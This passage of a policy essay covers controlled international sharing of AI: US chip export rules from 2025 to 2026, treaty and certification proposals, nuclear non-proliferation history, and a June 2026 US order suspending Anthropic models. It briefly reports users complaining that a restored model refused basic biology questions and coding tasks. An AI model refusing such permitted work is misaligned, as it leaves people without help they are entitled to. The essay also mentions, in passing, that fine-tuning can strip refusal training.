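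A recent case shows why location checks on chips might be worth the trouble. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports on allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies this. When Indonesian officials inspected its subsidiary there, they found server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed them. Officials needed a raid to discover this, while a location check might have shown within a day that the chips were elsewhere. But the check would have found nothing wrong if the chips had been in their racks and a Chinese company had been using them over the internet.

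Licences let a government review a sale in advance and attach conditions. They are slow, so in October 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, let trusted foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence each time. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security, and its government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. A body like the Collaborative could use a similar procedure. Vetting a data centre once and then supplying it for years would take less work than reviewing every shipment, though a poor country might struggle with the paperwork and security requirements.

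### The Diffusion Framework

The United States has tried several combinations of these controls since January 2025. Its record is probably the best available test of controlled compute sharing, although the controls were mainly meant to keep chips from rivals, especially China.

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Eighteen close allies could still buy almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes were almost entirely cut off. Most of the world was in a middle tier, where each country was limited until 2027 to roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time, unless its buyers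 qualified for an exception.

Some of these exceptions were generous. Any one buyer could receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in a calendar year (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance was about 1,700 of them. A university or hospital network could do a great deal with that many chips, but would have needed many more to train a frontier model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, trusted companies from the United States and certain partner countries could also get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while trusted companies from other countries not under embargo could get one for particular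 places.

These rules on chip sales were a fairly sensible way to separate benefit from hazard. Small buyers could get chips easily, while large buyers had to show they could be trusted. But the ranking of countries was hard to justify to those in the middle, and a national cap treats chips for hospitals the same as chips for any other use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, but not weights that a developer had published. A company might therefore have needed a licence to deliver a model under guard to one ministry in Nairobi, but not to put it on a public website. There were practical reasons for this, since no government can license copies that everyone already has, but it left the rule with no restriction on publishing weights, the kind of release that is hardest to undo.

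### Withdrawal and export promotion

The Framework hardly took effect, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Policy then turned towards selling American AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to models and applications, so that other countries would build on American technology rather than a rival's.

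In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its policy on chips for China itself. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory speed, including the H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The older controls on Chinese buyers stayed in place. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains guidance from June 2026 that sellers still needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose parent was headquartered there. Sellers therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example.

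The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The decision made sense when cloud computing mostly meant websites and office software. By 2026, it let companies legally train models on rented chips that they weren't allowed to own.

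### The rule of November 2026

BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Significant means more than 12 million units of TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already served such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

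The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. They could still run dozens of copies of K3.1 Pro, or retrain smaller models every week. To stop operators from dividing a large customer among several buildings, the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. But a customer who rents 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres might stay within the limit, and could use those chips to run a large model well, though not to train one efficiently.

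The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that companies based in the United States are exempt in these countries if they file monthly reports, and that countries which tolerate evasion may face penalties such as import restrictions.

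BIS formally abolished most of the Diffusion Framework at the same time, including its special category for model weights. American export rules are therefore now aimed much more at computing hardware than at the models made with it. The government has other powers, such as those it used in its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it no longer has a standing licence system designed for weights.

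The rule is quite a crude way of telling good uses from bad, because it mostly goes by who owns the customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", which extends to indirect ownership. A Chinese company that trains a cancer-screening model above the threshold is treated like one that trains a hacking model, while a criminal group in Europe isn't covered. The main exemption based on purpose is for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Someone will have to check that chips bought for these systems aren't also used to train language models.

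### What it may cost ordinary users

An Indonesian university that wants to rent compute from an Indonesian company may now have to wait while that company's suppliers apply for licences, but it can probably avoid the delay by renting from an American cloud company. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that American firms will have the same advantage in Thailand, where costs could rise. Exempting American companies may well reduce proliferation, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can supervise them more easily. It also steers users away from the local providers that a country would need if it wanted some independence. The bureau's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), repeats the commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

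Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A property consultant in Johor expected projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble raising funds. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built. That figure probably overstates the loss, because the same source said that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity just to secure the price, with half set aside for Chinese clients, so some of these data centres might never have been built anyway. The rule may have little effect on centres that mainly serve social media or online shopping.

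Governments in the region have been careful not to defend the smugglers. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country didn't want to be a hub for passing American chips to China, and Malaysia told its data centres to stop serving Megaspeed and six related companies after Washington blacklisted them on 24 November. But these governments are less willing to give up Chinese investment. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, but rejected similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). On 6 December he said tens of thousands of workers could be affected and that a common position among South-east Asian countries would strengthen their case (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to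 assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

The rule is less than three weeks old, and the figures so far cover investors and jobs, not how it affects hospitals or schools. If Chinese tenants leave existing data centres, local customers might get cheaper compute for a while. Over a longer period they could lose out, because a large foreign tenant often makes it worthwhile to build a data centre that smaller customers can also use.

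Changes in US policy may matter as much as any single rule. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington announced a worldwide system, dropped it, promoted exports, relaxed its policy on chips for China and then tightened controls on five countries that it hadn't previously singled out. These changes make it hard for a ministry to plan a data centre ten years ahead. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing of the tightening to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and to Trump's trip to meet Xi Jinping. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that Malaysian industry was asking for guidance and support.

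### Know-how

A supplier can't take back what an engineer learns on a training course or during a year at a foreign laboratory. How much this matters depends on what the engineer learns. A three-month course might teach engineers in Dakar to adapt an open speech model to Wolof, and they could use the same skills to remove a model's refusal training. But fine-tuning instructions are easy to find online, as are people who will do it for a fee, so the course adds little danger while considerably increasing what Senegal can do for itself. Experience of running a frontier training project is much rarer. It includes knowing how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together when some fail every day, which data to use, and how to recover when training goes wrong. Much of this knowledge never appears in papers, so a laboratory could avoid years of mistakes by hiring or hosting the right ten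 people.

Even these people couldn't produce a frontier model with 50 chips, but know-how multiplies what a developer can do with the chips it has. A method that halves the computation needed to reach some level of ability is as useful as twice the chips, so a supplier that teaches it in a seminar can undo half the effect of limiting a country's chips. It therefore makes sense to decide on the two together. A country with few chips can receive a lot of teaching at low risk, whereas one building a very large data centre should perhaps expect more questions about what its visiting researchers want to know.

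A poor country that pays to train its best engineers may also lose them to the companies it hoped to depend on less. This eases the worry about proliferation, but it defeats the purpose of the programme.

### What safety institutes should tell each other

Governments have had to work out how far to share knowledge about making AI safe, although sharing it seems to benefit everyone by making other countries' models safer. In November 2024 several of them held the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Members agreed to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) tries to define what is appropriate for the British and American institutes, which know more than the others because they are in the same countries as leading developers.

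Thurnherr first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or other institutes' ability to do the work. If it would, the next questions are whether the information could be commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help people build more capable systems or make national security worse. If the answer to both is clearly no, the institutes should share the information. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might tell a trusted ally. When the answers are less certain, they should decide case by case.

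The things that are easy to share include advice on how to set up an institute, standards for which models to test, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as the UK's Inspect. The hardest to share are model weights, companies' secret methods, access to unreleased models, test results from before a release, and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies. A leak could do more than expose the secret itself, because companies might stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers to demand information would then learn less about the next model.

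The middle group shows why safety knowledge and capability knowledge are hard to separate. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it, perhaps with special prompts, extra tools or further training. A full description of their methods helps another institute repeat the test, but it would also help someone who wanted the weapon. Test results can show a rival which lines of research are worth pursuing. Safety research itself often makes models more reliable, which is useful to hackers as well as hospitals.

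Thurnherr admits that the categories are too broad and that more precise ones would leave fewer uncertain cases. The risk probably depends largely on how much detail is shared. The British institute could tell its partners that a model passed a certain danger level in biology but keep the test questions secret. If good text about biological weapons is scarcer than compute, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, a leaked set of expert questions and answers would give an attacker what is harder to get. But without the questions, the partners would have to trust the result and wouldn't learn how to run such a test themselves, which was one of the reasons for sharing.

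The framework also seems too strict in one respect, because a clear yes on sensitivity rules out sharing with the network, however large the benefit. If thieves copied the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, every country would want to know that week so it could protect its power grid. Thurnherr does allow that less detailed reports of such incidents might be shareable. A warning could leave out how the thieves got in and still name the model and its abilities, so that other governments could start patching.

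## Access in exchange for safety commitments, and the nuclear record

Governments that share safety knowledge hope that each will use it to make its own AI safer. A supplier could instead give a country access to advanced AI only if it regulates AI at home and lets outsiders check that it does. Ho and colleagues suggested such terms for membership of the Collaborative, and other researchers have worked them out in more detail, usually with nuclear policy in mind.

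Suppose Ghana wants cheap use of a frontier model for its hospitals and advanced chips for its universities. It first passes a law requiring companies that train large models to notify a regulator and test the models, and requiring data centres to report their biggest customers. Outside experts then check that the regulator has the powers and staff to enforce the law. If it does, suppliers provide access to the model and ship the chips. The checks continue, and if the experts find that Ghana has let a company train a dangerous model in secret, the suppliers cut off access and stop shipping chips. If the bargain works, people in Ghana are less likely to misuse the shared AI, and Ghanaian companies are less likely to build dangerous AI of their own.

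### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Much of the design comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. Most governments want their airlines to fly to the biggest markets, so they have good reason to meet the standards.

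For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. To get a certificate, a country might have to license every model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (the level at which MAGIC would have imposed a ban), the companies that train such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Small countries that can't afford a technical regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

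Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which each certified country has to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which every government would rather leave to others. These laws would make punishment the default, so governments would have to make an effort to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. However, the stronger version is harder to launch, and if one very large market left, others might follow.

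The main reward in this scheme is trade, although the organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technology. This helps limit proliferation because a country can earn the right to sell software or cars abroad without receiving a powerful model. But the threat of losing trade only works on countries that export things made with AI. A country that exports cocoa and copper, and uses AI mostly in its ministries, would have little to lose. Customs officers would also probably struggle to find out which model helped design a gearbox. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to keep changing as a result.

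### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by the lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, made AI itself a larger part of the reward. Under its plan, the United States and its allies would form a group that most other states could join if they accepted three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the Global South. All members would work together to keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models from outsiders who might undercut the rules. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments.

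The plan relies on the threat of expulsion, which would cut a country off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks the founders could carry out this threat because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

Members could choose from benefits including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in deciding which benefits would attract them. Some people in the Global South feel that similar promises in nuclear treaties delivered little. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

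O'Keefe also warns that a country could break the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Benefit sharing therefore has to be both "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". O'Keefe leaves the design open, but subsidised access would meet both conditions, while sharing weights would not. Applying these conditions would therefore rule out much of what governments want when they ask for independence.

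### A treaty for chips and an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stays closest to the nuclear model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same two roles for AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Similarly, Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards.

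Chips suit this purpose because they are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a country that cheats soon falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has bought. The best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controlling them would leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected.

In a further step, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield expects the computers to be in the United States and the American government to make the main decisions, while notifying or consulting the allies. Joining the Secure Chips Agreement might be a condition for taking part. The project could serve its members through a central API, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which would adapt the model and run its own API. In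 the second case, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them.

This project would not include most of the countries that the Collaborative was meant to serve. In a footnote, Belfield compares their access to treaties that give poorer countries benefits in return for genetic resources or for preventing biological accidents. One thing these countries could offer in return for AI access is good regulation. AI misuse anywhere could harm rich countries, so good regulation in Ghana could also benefit people in Germany.

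Advisers in Washington have recommended looser deals with individual countries. In an article on replacing the Diffusion Framework, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as long as security measures kept those countries from overtaking the United States in compute. These conditions protect an American advantage but don't require anyone in the Gulf to test a model for biological risks, so a country could comply fully without becoming any safer.

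### What the access has to be worth

Even if access is valuable enough to make a government join, whether it then obeys the rules depends on a separate comparison. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch it cheating, *L* the value of the access it would lose, and *G* what it would gain by cheating. If it only cares about these amounts, it will obey when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a secret military model is worth $3 billion to a government, inspectors have a one in three chance of finding it, and future access is worth $6 billion. The expected loss from cheating is $2 billion, less than the model is worth, so the government cheats. To deter it, inspectors would need a better than one in two chance of finding the model, or suppliers would have to offer access worth more than $9 billion.

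*L* includes only the benefits that suppliers can take away. If the government has a copy of the weights that would still give it two-thirds of the benefit after expulsion, it would lose $2 billion instead of $6 billion, and would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. A generous gift of weights can therefore encourage a country to join while weakening its incentive to comply.

*L* also depends on what the country can get elsewhere. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a government that loses access to a better model loses only the difference between the two. As open models improve, suppliers have to offer something well ahead of them for expulsion to remain a meaningful threat. Their newest and most capable model is the most valuable thing they can offer, but it is probably also the most dangerous. Export rights, which Trager and colleagues suggest, or money would be safer rewards,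 but they might not be enough to persuade countries to accept strict rules.

Raising *p* is difficult too, because it isn't clear what inspectors should look for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found that the amount of training at which strict rules would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. It also quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that its tests can't currently certify a system as safe. An inspector can confirm that Ghana has a regulator and that the regulator tested a model, but at present nobody can say with confidence whether the model is safe.

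### States that stay out

The bargain is most attractive to governments that would have regulated AI anyway, since the rules require little change from them. A government that wants to use AI to attack its neighbours would have to give up the most, so it will probably stay out, or join and cheat.

Trager and colleagues also note that the IAEA's work has been easier because countries with nuclear weapons share an interest in keeping others from getting them. The leading AI powers, however, are competing with each other, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, as states are believed to have done through the IAEA. The proposed organisation would therefore not normally inspect companies in the most advanced countries. National regulators would inspect them, and the organisation would check the regulators. This should prevent many leaks, but it relies on the honesty of regulators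 in the countries with the most dangerous models.

An agency that included China could stop countries from undercutting each other's rules, but Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely because of general rivalry, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies should be able to join. A group without China could still withhold chips that China can't make in large numbers. But it couldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, which any country that disliked the group's terms could use.

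Military AI is mostly outside these plans. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services because they expect agreement on civilian AI to come sooner. O'Keefe admits that governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects than those of private companies. Excluding military AI makes the proposals more realistic, but it also means that a state could receive civilian AI under the agreement and use what its engineers learned to build weapons, which is the main worry in the history of nuclear assistance.

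### Nuclear bargains from 1946 to the fuel bank

The first and most ambitious plan for sharing nuclear technology safely came in 1946, when an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or control all the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license countries to do the less dangerous work themselves. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, from under 1% in nature to a few per cent for most power reactors or around 90% for a bomb.

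The committee thought that inspections alone would fail if countries could run their own enrichment plants, because inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. If only the Authority could run them, finding any other plant would be enough to prove a violation. MAGIC's ban on large training runs outside a single laboratory follows much the same reasoning. The committee also hoped that technicians could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing it with other material so that it was no longer useful for weapons. Scientists had to qualify this claim within weeks, because a country with the right equipment could undo the process. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have a similar weakness.

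Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, while the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. Neither side gave way, and the Authority was never created.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with uranium contribute some of it to an international agency, which would store it and use it for peaceful purposes. The proposal led to the IAEA, but the agency came mainly to inspect and promote nuclear technology rather than hold a large stock of fuel. Meanwhile, the United States and other suppliers gave or sold research reactors, fuel and training directly to dozens of countries in exchange for promises of peaceful use.

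The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, turned such promises into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The treaty doesn't specify whether this right includes enrichment. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a country can get close to a weapon without clearly breaking the rules. A treaty that promised every country "peaceful AI" would have the same gap unless it specified whether this meant using a model, holding its weights or training one.

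India's nuclear program showed how a promise of peaceful use could fail. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised both that it would use them peacefully. The IAEA did not inspect the reactor. India extracted plutonium from its used fuel and in May 1974 exploded a device, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the NPT. It could also argue that it had kept its word, because the agreements hadn't clearly ruled out such an explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but neither supplier could take back the plutonium or the training. The main supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports, and became much more cautious about selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

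Some later agreements closed the gap in Article IV by setting stricter terms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the United Arab Emirates, in 2009, and later Taiwan signed agreements that met what American officials had called the "Gold Standard". Taiwan had to give up making nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. But suppliers that want a customer or an ally don't always insist on their strictest terms. Soon after the Taiwanese agreement, a senior State Department official said publicly that she disliked the term "Gold Standard" because it seemed to disparage other agreements.

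The IAEA's fuel bank offers countries reactor fuel without sharing the dangerous technology used to enrich uranium. Since 2019 the agency has kept a stock of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large power reactor. Several governments and an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett paid for it. A country in good standing that accepts full IAEA safeguards can buy from the bank at market prices if its normal supply fails for reasons other than technical or commercial ones.

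The bank removes one legitimate reason for building an enrichment plant, the fear that foreign suppliers will cut off a country's fuel. It doesn't help when a government wants the plant itself, for prestige or to keep open the option of building a bomb. Iran continued to enrich uranium even though Russia supplied the fuel for its power reactor. The bank also doesn't require its customers to give up enrichment, because many countries consider enrichment their right under Article IV and would have opposed such a condition.

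### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Researchers have tried to find out whether India's case was typical. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examines new data on sensitive nuclear assistance, which Kroenig defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and the facilities for making it (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*). Kroenig found that such transfers were an important determinant of which countries acquired nuclear weapons. France, for example, gave Israel sensitive assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967 (Kroenig, 2010, *Exporting the Bomb*). The finding is unsurprising, but it suggests that lack of technology had been holding some countries back.

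In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even ordinary civilian help, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying research and power reactors, made recipients more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. His statistical analysis used a data set he compiled of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, which he describes in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009). In his view, "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

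In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested the multilateral side of the bargain with data on technical cooperation, the help the IAEA gives member states. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment, were more likely to seek weapons, even though the IAEA gives this help under its own rules and for peaceful purposes. This finding raises doubts about any plan to reward countries through an international body.

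Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that the historical link between energy programmes and weapons is weaker than people usually assume. He accepted that an energy programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb, but argued that it also has political effects that make the country less likely to do so. Other governments watch such a country more closely and are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, which could cut off foreign fuel and parts for its power stations.

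These results conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which include help for countries that never built a power station, whereas Miller looked at energy programmes. A government may ask for civilian help because it wants weapons, in which case the help and the weapons programme have a common cause. Statistical controls for factors such as military threats can reduce this problem but can't remove it, since a government's intentions are usually secret. Four critics, including Kroenig, responded to Fuhrmann in the exchange *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), which appeared in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's research had found the danger in sensitive transfers, a much narrower category.

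Estimates of how civilian nuclear help affects proliferation are also uncertain because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can change the result a great deal. A large relative effect may also be small in absolute terms. If a country had a one in 500 chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year and civilian help tripled it, the chance would be 0.6%, though even that might be too high for a weapon that can destroy a city.

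The evidence that nuclear assistance spreads weapons is strongest for help with making bomb material, and weaker and more disputed for reactors and training. The closest AI equivalents to help with bomb material are probably model weights and the experience of running a frontier training project. This gives some support to offering countries the use of a model before either of those. But Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guided suppliers when they offered civilian help, and Kroenig argues that strategy explains sensitive assistance better than profit does. AI suppliers may also relax their conditions for a useful ally, and the American interest in Gulf data centres could easily become an example.

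### Counting uranium and counting models

Nuclear safeguards depend on uranium and plutonium being physical materials. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a country might need about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, to make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the containers and come back later to see whether any is missing. But if a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

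Inspectors may find no sign that model weights have been stolen, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and the inventory stays correct. They could check who had access to the computers and how much data left the building, but they couldn't establish how many copies existed elsewhere. A country that broke the agreement could also give copies to its allies and still keep its own.

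Belfield compares the allied project to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium under guard to power stations. The comparison works fairly well for an API, since members would get the output and the project would keep the technology, but much less well for weights. Reactor fuel has already had well over half the enrichment work that a bomb requires, and it is reasonably safe only because the remaining work takes an enrichment plant, which is expensive and fairly hard to hide. Someone who receives a frontier model's weights also has most of the work done for them, but can finish it without such a plant, as the cheap attack on Llama 2-Chat showed.

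Nuclear fuel also has a narrower range of uses than AI. A power station burns it to make electricity, and nobody can do much else with it without breaking the rules in a way that inspectors would notice. O'Keefe regards AI's far wider range of harmless uses as the most obvious flaw in the comparison with highly enriched uranium. These uses make AI more worth sharing, but they also make a harmful project easier to hide. A weapons project could be harder to notice in a data centre full of hospital work than in a nuclear power programme, where inspectors know what a diversion looks like. The restraints that Miller describes might therefore be weaker for AI.

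Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Inspectors can count them, and Belfield points out that fewer companies make them than make the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in producing advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This probably explains why all three proposals include controls on chips. The proposals therefore depend on dangerous models continuing to need a great many chips, and Belfield accepts that they would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

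Inspectors could contribute to such a change. Someone who visits a uranium plant might remember part of a design but would still have to build the machines. An AI inspector might learn a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and could pass it on in a short conversation. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA began to use intelligence from member states, which it protected by limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. They also suggest that a leading state could recommend a safety standard without giving the technical reasons, although they expect other countries to find such advice less convincing.

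Governments also had time to learn from early mistakes in the nuclear system. The IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for full inspections came more than a decade after its founding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed only after India's nuclear test. If an AI agency took as long to develop, the models it was designed for would be many generations out of date before it finished its first full set of rules.

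## Withdrawing access and the dependence it creates

Trading AI access for good behaviour only works if the supplier can withdraw that access. An API provider can cut off a country in minutes, which is a large part of why sharing API access is safer than sharing weights. But a provider can also cut a country off for reasons unrelated to safety, and its own government can order it to. The United States gave such an order in June 2026, and for almost three weeks the public had no access to what was probably the most capable model on general sale.

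### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

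*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the order's terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The same requirement applied to a nurse in Toronto and a Russian intelligence officer. On its face, the order also covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's protections before launch. Americans could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

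On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The list would not have encouraged the G7 allies, who had been discussing access for "trusted partners" that month.

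*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and widened the release in July.

The US government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that passed more requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to the article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model now refused basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for its research. Anthropic made no such commitments to the countries whose access it had cut off.

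Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 had to wait longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to international partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted defenders. In practice, a foreign bank or power company now needed approval from both Anthropic and the US government, and its own government had no formal part in either decision.

The suspension probably did little direct harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had built a service around it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A cut-off would be much more serious for a country that had spent three years moving its hospital records, tax office and schools onto one model, especially if the order covered the older models too.

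Americans' loss of access may even have protected foreigners, because an order that shuts out a company's domestic customers is expensive, and both the company and the government had strong reasons to end it quickly. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in real time, the government could have barred foreigners for months with much less disruption to Americans. Stricter identity checks, which providers want for catching attackers and distillers, would therefore also make it easier to cut off a particular country.

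### Why the government acted

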